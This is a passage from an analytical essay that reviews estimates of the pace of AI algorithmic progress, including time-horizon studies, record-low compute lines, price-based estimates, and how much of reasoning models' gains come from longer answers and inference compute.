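A later estimate also gives little support for a much lower rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated algorithmic progress from METR's time horizons. They first needed to know how much extra training compute raises the time horizon when methods stay the same. To find out, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They could then calculate the rate from

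growth in efficiency = (growth in time horizon)/γ − growth in training compute

The growth rates are logarithmic, and γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. They estimated γ at about 0.45. At that value, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year for time horizons to double every seven months. After subtracting the growth in training compute, they attributed about 3.5-fold a year to algorithms, with a 95% interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. They note that this closely matches the estimate in the 2024 language study.

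Comparing models within a family avoids part of the selection problem, because the models share a training recipe. But two families are a small sample, and the result is sensitive to γ. Algorithms would contribute a gain of about 2.8-fold a year if γ were 0.50, and about 5-fold if it were 0.40.

This sensitivity also means that algorithmic progress could accelerate while the trend in capability stayed constant. Whitfill and colleagues found some signs that time horizons respond less to extra compute in larger models. If γ fell from 0.50 to 0.40 while time horizons and training compute kept growing at their old rates, efficiency growth would have to rise from 2.8-fold to 5-fold a year. The evidence for such a fall is weak, because the larger Llama models may have had too little training data for their size, and adjusting for this made the relationship closer to a straight line.

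Their model also assumes that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so it cannot test whether the rate changed. METR's later figures cast doubt on this assumption because they show time horizons doubling much faster since 2024.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. If so, halving the growth rate of compute would soon halve the rate of algorithmic progress. An acceleration after 2024 could therefore come partly from companies running more experiments, even if researchers were no better at finding ideas.

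### How soon an acceleration would show up in capability

Newer datasets are better for detecting a change of pace, at least in capability. In 2025, Ho and colleagues simulated how quickly their benchmark-based index would reveal a sudden acceleration. They generated artificial scores for models that improved at a constant rate and then faster, while the benchmarks became harder at a steady pace. They then applied their one-breakpoint test, which reported an acceleration if the slope after the estimated break was steep enough compared with the slope before it.

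With a moderate amount of noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Larger accelerations changed the delay little. Noise mattered much more, since raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

However, when Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They describe the method as ad hoc and recommend it only for identifying possible accelerations to investigate further.

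A false-positive rate of 38% makes a detection much weaker evidence of acceleration. Suppose the method never misses a real acceleration, and an analyst initially thinks there is a 50% chance that progress has accelerated. A positive result would raise that probability to 1/(1 + 0.38), or 72%. If the initial probability were 10%, a positive result would raise it to only 23%.

On real data, the method found a break in April 2024, the same month as in Epoch AI's analysis of the ECI. Progress was 1.95 times as fast after the break as before it. This is just below the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues had chosen, so the method would not have reported it. A straight line fitted at the start of September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated models' capabilities over the following year.

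These results concern capability. A change in the rate of algorithmic progress would be harder to detect because researchers would also need to know how much compute each model took to train, which Epoch AI notes is often unknown. If an outsider overestimates a model's training compute by a factor of three, the model will look three times less efficient than it is, enough to hide about a year of progress at the old rate.

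## Whether newer efficiency estimates show a faster rate

Several researchers have estimated algorithmic progress from language models released since 2023. Most of their figures exceed the roughly threefold annual gain that Ho and colleagues found for earlier models, and one is as high as 60-fold. But the studies measure performance differently and count different parts of training, so a higher figure could mean faster progress or just a broader definition of it.

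### Record lows in training compute

The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. Scher found that the training compute needed to match an existing capability fell either 16-fold or about 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on the averaging method. The halving time is about three months at the lower rate and two at the higher.

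Like Hernandez and Brown, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached a given level of performance with less training compute than any earlier model. Scher took the compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and the capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, then repeated the fit for scores from 5 to 65, in steps of five, and averaged the slopes.

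For a score of 20, the line starts with GPT-4, released in March 2023, which scored 21.5. Of the 51 models in the data that reached 20, eight are on the line, the last from July 2025. The line falls 8.6-fold a year, or about 150-fold over the 28 months. The table shows this and some of the other results.

| Score | First model | Last model on the line | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
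|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | March 2023 | April 2024 | 3 | 70× |
| 20 | March 2023 | July 2025 | 8 | 8.6× |
| 25 | July 2024 | July 2025 | 7 | 210× |
| 40 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 6 | 16.5× |
| 45 | February 2025 | September 2025 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | August 2025 | September 2025 | 2 | 2.1× |

The 16-fold rate is the median slope. The 57-fold rate is a weighted average, for which Scher chose each line's weight by judgement and gave zero weight to lines for scores of 50 and above. Much of the gap comes from the line for a score of 45. Without it, the weighted average would drop to about 25-fold.

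The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with an estimated tenth of the compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody improved algorithms tenfold in that week. Removing any single model still leaves a rate of at least 3,300-fold a year, but the line covers less than seven months, so modest differences between models produce enormous yearly rates. The line for a score of 10 is even more fragile because it has only three models. Leaving one out can change the yearly fall from 70-fold to 1.15-fold or to 10-million-fold, depending on which.

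One commenter argued that the results depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both models, which left the median at 16-fold and cut the weighted average to 44-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim and agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress, but still considered the method unreliable because the results varied so widely.

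Scher's lines can't show whether the pace changed in 2024. The four that start in March 2023 have a median rate of about 13-fold, and the four that start between December 2024 and February 2025 have a median of about 21-fold. But the later lines cover less than a year and use higher score thresholds, which tend to give faster rates even when the underlying pace is constant.

Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about 11 times less training compute, equivalent to a 46-fold reduction per year. However, the newer model is a reasoning model and used about seven times as many tokens to answer the index's questions. Scher estimates that running the index cost $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one.

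### The benchmark-based estimate of sixfold a year

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues get a central estimate of sixfold a year. They assume that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the slope of the scaling curve and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimated k at 0.168, the average for three families of Meta models: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

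The result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from LLaMA 2 alone gives an efficiency gain of fourfold a year, and LLaMA gives fivefold, but LLaMA 3.1 gives 20-fold because its capability rises less with extra compute. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result and don't know why it differs, but they have no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, their central estimate would have been much closer to the old figure.

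They also tried several other methods on much the same data.

| Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Main method, most efficient models | 9× | 3–40× |
| Main method with distilled models included | 5× | 2–40× |
| Slope k from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Slope k from all models, most efficient models | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
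| Regression on compute and date together | 20× | 7–40× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

Estimating k from all models uses far more data, but probably underestimates the rate. Later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the estimated effect of compute includes some of the gain from algorithms. The regression includes the date to separate the two effects, but this is difficult because compute and algorithms improved together. Direct comparison, which is close to Scher's method, avoids estimating k but relies on a handful of models at each level.

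These methods give central estimates from 2.7-fold to 20-fold a year, so the choice of method affects the estimate by more than the difference between the old figure of 3 and the new figure of 6. The direct comparisons also show no clear acceleration. At the two highest levels of capability, which only recent models have reached, compute requirements fell just twofold a year.

### Falling prices of open models

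In *The Price of Progress* (2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved efficiency about threefold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the price per token. They then estimated how quickly that cost fell for a given score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance.

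The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics problems. Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits, so Gundlach and colleagues separately estimated the decline for open-weight models, which any company can run. Competition should keep the price of these models close to the cost of the hardware. Their cost fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics.

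Finally, Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of hardware improvements. They assumed that these cut costs by 30% a year, so they divided by 1/0.7, or 1.43, and got 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold. But the Epoch AI analysis they cite describes a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, or a factor of 1.3. Dividing by that would give about 3.5-fold and 3.6-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate depends on which models they include. When they include all open models, rather than only those offering the best value, the hardware-adjusted gain on the mathematics problems drops to 1.9-fold a year. On the science questions the gain disappears, with an estimate of 0.85 and a 90% interval of 0.43 to 1.70. They suggest that many developers were optimising for other goals, such as speed.

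The cost of using a model and the compute needed to train it can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company halves the number of parameters in a model and trains it on four times as much data, and the score stays the same. Each token now takes half as much compute to produce, but training takes twice as much. Efficiency would seem to have doubled if measured by price, even though the training compute needed for that score had also doubled. Reasoning models can do the reverse, reaching a score with less training but writing many more tokens for each answer.

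*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) nevertheless pools this inference estimate with the older training estimates because the rates are close. It notes that the inference estimate comes from two benchmarks and a small group of open models over a short period. Because inference efficiency and training efficiency are different quantities, their similar rates are weak evidence about either and cannot show whether training efficiency has accelerated.

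### A comparison with GPT-3 and an overall guess

Epoch AI compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Epoch AI looks at how MMLU scores rise with compute in older GPT models that do not reason at length, then estimates how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The result is an efficiency gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

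Over five years, this is a gain of between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold. Both models used a similar amount of training compute, which avoids one common problem with such comparisons. But the comparison covers only one pair of models and one benchmark, and it averages over the whole period. The result is therefore consistent with either a steady threefold rate or slower progress until 2023 followed by a surge.

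In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guessed that algorithmic progress was about tenfold a year, counting all training compute, including post-training. His 80% interval was 2-fold to 50-fold, and he said his answer might change from one day to the next. He was unsure how fast progress had been before post-training became so important, but thought it might have sped up in recent years.

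Ho's guess of tenfold a year is not directly comparable with the older estimate of threefold, because his includes post-training and the older one does not. His essay also lists an informal estimate from Anthropic, given without reasoning, that post-training improves efficiency threefold a year. If pre-training and post-training each contributed threefold, the total would be ninefold, even if neither had accelerated.

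### Why a higher figure may not mean acceleration

Later publications often put these estimates side by side. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a single range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year, based on the 2024 language study, Ho's essay and Scher's analysis. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the sixfold estimate for modern models as higher than earlier ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2-fold to 6-fold, from a 2024 study. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of its research on the subject, had no estimate of the overall rate newer than Ho's.

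The newer estimates are higher partly because researchers switched from measuring text prediction to measuring benchmark performance, which post-training and better data improve much more than they improve text prediction. Scher's index may raise the estimate further because it includes tasks that require software tools, which hardly any developers trained models to use two years earlier.

Counting gains from post-training also raises the estimate. These gains are real, so including them makes the newer figures more complete, but it also means they can't be fairly compared with a figure that left post-training out. To show an acceleration, researchers would need to know how quickly post-training was improving before 2023, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

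Distillation also raises the estimate, because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10²⁵ FLOP and uses its outputs to train a small one with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the two perform equally well. The small model appears 50 times as efficient, although the company has used slightly more compute in total than it used for the large model alone. If the large model's compute were divided among ten such small models, each would account for about one-eighth as much compute as the large model.

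Whether this is an error depends on the question. Scher asks how soon other developers can match an existing capability, and they can often use existing models to do so. But ignoring the larger model's compute is misleading if the question is whether better methods are arriving faster, particularly if distillation has become more common. Ho and colleagues found that including distilled models made little difference, changing the rate from sixfold to fivefold. However, companies often don't disclose distillation, so the supposedly undistilled group may contain some distilled models.

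Companies also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing nine recent benchmarks for which major laboratories had reported results with ten for which they had not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant.

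Even so, a gap of this size could affect the efficiency estimate. With k at 0.168, 0.12 units corresponds to a doubling of training compute. If tuning had created the whole gap over two years, it would have inflated the yearly rate by a factor of 1.4, and the sixfold estimate would fall to about fourfold. The test is also fairly crude, since a company can train for a skill without publishing a score on a benchmark of that skill. Ho thinks tuning should make people slightly more sceptical of fast progress, but not by much, because models do generalise to some extent.

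Most estimates also leave out post-training compute, which companies rarely publish, so recent models appear to have used less compute than they did. Scher believes post-training compute is less than 10% of pre-training compute for the vast majority of models in the analysis, though not for Grok 4.

Leaving out inference compute also raises the estimate, especially because Scher uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort level. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that progress among the best-value models was about half as fast when they held the cost of running the benchmark constant.

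Scher had to leave out many proprietary models, including o1, because their training compute is unknown, and this could have made the estimated rate too high or too low. If o1 reached Grok 3's level with less compute, including it would have made the line for that level less steep. The commenter, however, thought such omissions would usually make the estimated rate too low.

### One method applied to several years

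A better test for acceleration is to use the same method before and after the suspected change. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) comes closest. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to study 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its equation splits performance into the effects of training compute, release period, developer and individual model. The release period effect represents progress shared across the field.

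In their results, a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.789. Models released from July 2024 onwards have log-odds 0.692 higher than models released before October 2023, at the same compute and for the same developer. The gain in efficiency is therefore 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5-fold. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the old estimate.

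Progress looks much faster in the same data if only the record lows are counted. The least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. Some of this drop is real progress by individual companies, but some could be chance. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th, even after they accounted for developer and release period.

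With that much variation, the least compute needed to reach a given score will fall as more models are released, even if algorithms don't improve. Suppose five models have reached a certain score, and a few years later fifty have. If efficiency varies as widely as Mertens and colleagues found, and follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the best of the fifty would typically need about a fifth as much compute as the best of the five. Scher's method is susceptible to this effect because it keeps only the record-setting models.

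Mertens and colleagues also estimate that efficiency in the period in between, from October 2023 to June 2024, was 7.8 times as high as in the first period. In the final period it was 7.5 times as high as in the first. Nearly all of the measured improvement therefore came before mid-2024, with no acceleration afterwards. However, the estimates are imprecise. One standard error for the middle period is a factor of 1.7, so there could have been some progress in the final period.

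The size of the gain again depends on the sample. For the ten major developers alone, it is 2.2-fold, or 1.6-fold a year, and not statistically significant. For those developers' larger models, it is 51-fold, or about 11-fold a year, mainly because performance in that group rises less with compute. For the full sample on a mathematics benchmark, the gain is 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Mertens and colleagues think this may be because some companies targeted mathematics.

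The analysis excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, for lack of data on the compute they use while answering. The flat result after mid-2024 therefore applies only to other language models. If algorithmic progress sped up around that time, the speedup probably came from the excluded models.

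## How much of the gain from reasoning models is algorithmic

On tests of mathematics and science, the first reasoning models did about as well as older methods would have done with ten times as much pre-training compute. But they also wrote much longer answers, so part of the improvement came from using more compute on each question. Nearly all of the gain looks algorithmic if researchers count only training compute, but if they also count inference compute, the gain shrinks as people use the model more and can disappear with heavy use.

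### The tenfold estimate

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed to match o1. To calculate this compute-equivalent gain, they fitted an S-shaped curve to one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, to predict a model's benchmark score from its pre-training compute. They found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, then divided it by the compute that went into the model without reasoning training.

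For o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the result is about 9. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for o1-preview and o3, and on two mathematics tests. MATH level 5 is a set of high-school competition problems, and OTIS Mock AIME imitates a harder American competition. The comparison with o3 is the most speculative, because OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.

They had enough data to try this for only one other family, Anthropic's Claude. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. Across both families, the gains ranged from 1-fold (no gain) to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about tenfold. That is plausibly more than the transformer contributed, at least on these tests, and equals about two years of progress at the old rate of threefold a year. For the OpenAI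 models, reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

The estimated gain depends on how quickly performance rises with compute. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model scores 50% and its reasoning version scores 75%. This raises the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by 1.1. If ten times as much compute also raises the log-odds by 1.1, the reasoning version's gain is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. If ten times as much compute raises them by only 0.8, the gain is equivalent to an increase of 10^(1.1/0.8), or about 24-fold.

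Ho and Berg warn that their curve may overstate the effect of compute, because later GPT models also had better methods. The curve is therefore probably too steep, which would make the estimated gain from reasoning too small. They also had data on few models, some of which may have been trained on the test questions. The upper end of the range comes from a comparison with a model that nobody could have built, because there is not enough text to pre-train one that large.

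### Better training or longer answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an optional "extended thinking" mode, so Ho and Berg could separate the effects of training and longer thinking. They calculated the gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the mode on and with it off, then divided one by the other. Training and longer thinking contributed roughly equally. Because the two effects multiply, a tenfold gain would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each. Extended thinking multiplied the number of output tokens by 10 to 20.

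However, even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain that this method attributes to training came from longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used the same data to correct for this. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and found that they lay close to a straight line. He then measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below that line. This gap is the benefit of training when both models write the same number of tokens, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more.

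| Benchmark | Points gained from training | Points gained from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The Mock AIME figure is probably too extreme, because scores must stay between 0% and 100% and so cannot follow a straight line forever. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and training still made much the smaller of the two contributions.

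These results explain part of the disagreement with Ho and Berg. On MATH level 5, answers up to 30 times as long added 28 points, or about 19 points for every tenfold increase in length. Doubling the length would add nearly 6 points, as much as the training itself added, so with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet owed about half of its improvement on this test to longer answers. The analyses also use different units, since Ord measures the gain in percentage points and Ho and Berg measure it in equivalent amounts of compute.

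A rule of thumb in Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) also suggests that longer answers account for much of the gain. Ord cites estimates by Jones and by Epoch AI that 1,000 times as much inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times as much training compute. If the same relationship holds for smaller increases, 30 times as much inference compute is worth about 10 times as much training compute (30^(2/3) ≈ 10). Longer answers could then account for all of the tenfold gain.

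But Ord's division depends on the order in which he makes the changes. He first adds the training and then lengthens the answers. A model without that training could not have made good use of answers 30 times as long, and Ord agrees that the training made them useful. If longer answers alone would have added nothing to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on MATH level 5, lengthening the answers first would credit training with all 34 points. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley values in the older studies do, would then give 20 points to training and 14 to longer answers, which lowers the share from longer answers from 82% to 41%.

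It is too strong to assume that a model without reasoning training gains nothing from extra inference compute, because there are ways to use it other than a longer chain of thought. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between extending one chain of thought, sampling several complete answers and choosing one by voting or checking, and searching through partial solutions. These methods need different amounts of compute and fail in different ways, so accuracy figures are hard to compare unless researchers report which method they used. Ord's data cannot show how much Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have gained from the same inference compute, which also depends on the method.

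### How the gain shrinks with use

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress by training compute alone, so a reasoning model's higher score counts fully as algorithmic progress, no matter how much text the model generates. This definition is reasonable for predicting which capabilities a laboratory can reach with its next training run, but less helpful for predicting what those capabilities will cost to use.

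Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than the models they came from, but needed about 30 times as much inference compute to get their best results. A company can spread the one-time cost of training over all its users, but it pays for inference every time someone asks a question. Leading companies were already spending more on running their models than on training them.

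The difference is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a company has an ordinary model with 100 billion parameters, trained on ten trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The company can improve the model in either of two ways, which lead to the same score:

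- It can add reasoning training, which raises training compute by 10%. Answers are then 20 times as long, and each takes 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.
- It can train a larger ordinary model with ten times as much compute, divided evenly between more parameters and more data. The model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each answer takes 6.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

The table adds training and inference together. The measured gain is the larger model's total divided by the reasoning model's.

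| Questions answered | Larger ordinary model (FLOP) | Reasoning model (FLOP) | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 9.1× |
| 100 million | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 8.6× |
| 1 billion | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.7× |
| 10 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.4× |
| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.3× |

The reasoning model and the larger ordinary model use the same total compute after about 16 billion questions. A service that answers a billion questions a day would reach that point in 16 days, and after that the larger ordinary model would have used less. This example assumes that every question needs a long answer. If users turn reasoning on only for hard problems, the gain lasts longer.

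*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), a study from shortly before o1's release, gives a general formula for this trade-off. Suppose a developer could make a model M times larger and train it on the same data. With the same total compute, the developer could instead keep the smaller model and multiply its inference compute by

M + 3 × (D_pretrain/D_inference) × (M − 1)

D_pretrain is the number of tokens in the pre-training data, and D_inference is the number the model processes in use. The 3 appears because a token costs three times as much compute in training as in use. For a model 14 times larger, the size the study tested, the formula gives these results:

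| Inference tokens compared with pre-training tokens | Affordable increase in inference compute |
|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 404× |
| The same number | 53× |
| Ten times as many | 18× |

A model that people rarely use can therefore think for a very long time before it uses more total compute than a larger one. The study found that extra inference compute generally worked better than a larger model when there were fewer inference tokens than pre-training tokens, and that the larger model did better when there were more. The example above is similar, since 16 billion answers of ordinary length total 16 trillion tokens, 1.6 times the pre-training data.

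Developers can also plan for inference compute before they train a model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives a method for choosing the model's size and amount of training data to minimise training and inference compute together, given how many tokens the developer expects the model to process. If that number is small compared with the pre-training data, the result is almost the same as under the Chinchilla scaling law. Once inference counts, the most efficient model depends on how much people will use it.

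### Whether the extra cost lasts

Ord concludes that reasoning models impose a continuing cost on their users. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that users must pay for those outputs. But it argues that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold each year.

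Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 did as well with about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or 5.2-fold a year. At the fastest rate Epoch AI suggests, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

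Developers bring the cost down by training smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones, producing each token with less computation, and buying better hardware. They can also teach models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

Epoch AI is cautious about how long this will continue. Very small models may never have strong general abilities, however good their training. Models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to be less reliable outside benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may overstate what users experience. The 5-fold to 10-fold range matches the fall in prices that Gundlach and colleagues found across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, but they estimate that algorithms produced only about a threefold gain per year.

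Falling costs do not show how much of the original gain was algorithmic. Cheaper hardware and more efficient token generation would also make the larger ordinary model cheaper to run, so they barely change how the reasoning model compares with it. Shorter reasoning would change the comparison: if the reasoning model in the example needed 4,000 tokens per answer instead of 20,000, its measured gain after 10 billion questions would be 4.5-fold instead of 1.4-fold. Less of the gain would then come from extra compute and more from better algorithms, because the model would reach the same score with less total compute.

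The newest capabilities may not get cheaper even as the cost of older ones falls. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* suggests that a shortage of computing power could raise the price of the best models, especially for long tasks that AI agents carry out, while everyday users switch to smaller models that quickly catch up.

Another reply to Ord, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that a model may use more compute because it is doing a larger task. Suppose one model spends $2 on a task that would cost $100 in human labour, and its successor spends $16 on a task that would cost $800. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but in both cases it is 2% of the human cost. Redwood Research argues that the worrying kind of progress is the kind that raises this percentage, because it has to stop once AI costs as much as human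 labour.

Redwood Research suspects that in 2025 models mostly took on longer tasks at a similar fraction of the human cost. It thinks results such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad were exceptions that probably relied on much more compute relative to human effort. Its charts use made-up data, so this is an informed guess. One reader proposed testing it by checking whether inference costs are doubling faster than the length of tasks that models can complete.

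This argument applies more to later progress than to Ord's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He compared models on the same benchmark questions, so bigger tasks do not explain why the newer model used more tokens.

### A controlled comparison

Comparisons between commercial models always leave some doubt about what else changed. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, avoided this problem by training their own models. They had a large open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off, producing 1.6 million pairs of answers, 1.3 million on general subjects and 300,000 on mathematics. They then trained five smaller models, with between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the answers with reasoning, the answers without it, or a mixture.

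On mathematics and general open-ended questions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning answers matched or came close to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the ordinary ones. The benefits were less consistent on general multiple-choice questions, and models below 1.5 billion parameters did about as well when trained on the ordinary answers.

The larger model has nearly five times as many parameters, so pre-training it on the same amount of text would take nearly five times as much compute. By the usual measure, reasoning was therefore worth a factor of up to about five, the same order of magnitude as Ho and Berg's estimate. But on open-ended tasks, reasoning raised the compute for each answer about sevenfold. At that rate, the small reasoning model would use about 1.5 times as much compute per answer as the large ordinary one.

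Boizard and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared accuracy directly with compute. Models trained on ordinary answers were always at least as accurate as any alternative that used the same compute. This was true for both the compute used to train the small models and the compute they used to answer. Using a larger model trained this way reliably improved accuracy without a large increase in compute.

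Reasoning became more competitive as models grew. Ordinary models stopped improving earlier, and above about 7 billion parameters the reasoning models came close to being the most efficient choices for inference. Models trained only on reasoning answers were never among the most efficient to train, but larger models trained on a mixture were. Boizard and colleagues also noticed that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones. Cutting off long answers at a fixed limit saved compute but reduced accuracy too much to be worthwhile.

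The experiment is good evidence that a gain in training efficiency can require more compute at inference. It is weaker evidence of how large the gain is at the frontier, because the biggest model had only 14 billion parameters and the benefits were still growing with size. The small models also learned only by imitation, so the experiment could not measure how much reinforcement learning adds to a model that has no stronger one to copy.

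### Large gains in mathematics, small ones elsewhere

The size of the gain also depends on the task. Ho and Berg estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models barely beat the trend for ordinary models on GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, and on a benchmark for creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing when it compared o1-preview with GPT-4o.

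Ho and Berg compared pairs of reasoning and ordinary models on the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection. Only about 10% showed essentially no gain, and most showed an improvement of more than five percentage points. However, benchmarks usually have definite answers that are easy to check, and reasoning training works best on tasks of that kind. A similar comparison on everyday work might find more cases with little or no gain.

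Much of the difference probably comes from how easily answers can be checked, since a short story is much harder to mark than a mathematics answer. Tests such as GeoBench may also depend more on how well a model understands images. But neither explanation fits every case. Reasoning models do notably better on VPCT, which also uses images. On AidanBench, which asks for creative open-ended answers, o1 and several other reasoning models outscored GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model known for its writing that probably took more compute to train.

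The gain from reasoning on a combined measure of capability therefore depends on which tests the measure includes. If reasoning gives a tenfold gain on a mathematics benchmark and no gain on a second test, the geometric mean of the gains is about 3.2. Replacing the second test with another mathematics benchmark that has the same tenfold gain would raise the mean to 10, with no change in the models.

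Newer models show a similar pattern when they think for longer. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, treats each thinking level of a model as a separate test-taker. Raising the level from medium to high increased ability, measured in log-odds, by 0.26 on logical reasoning and 0.22 on quantitative reasoning, but by only 0.12 to 0.13 on world knowledge and spatial tasks. If a model would otherwise get a typical question right half the time, a gain of 0.26 would raise its chance to about 56%, and a gain of 0.12 to about 53%. The benefit can also run out, as it did for GPT 5.4 Pro, where going from high to the highest level added only 0.012, well within the margin of error.

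Changing the thinking level of one model is a better test of the effect of reasoning than comparing different models. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), a study of emotional support, found no effect in 11 comparisons that switched thinking on and off within the same model. The paper withdrew its initial claim that reasoning training made models worse at this task, which was based on three reasoning models scoring about two points lower than ordinary chat models.

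## Whether reasoning models brought one jump or a faster trend

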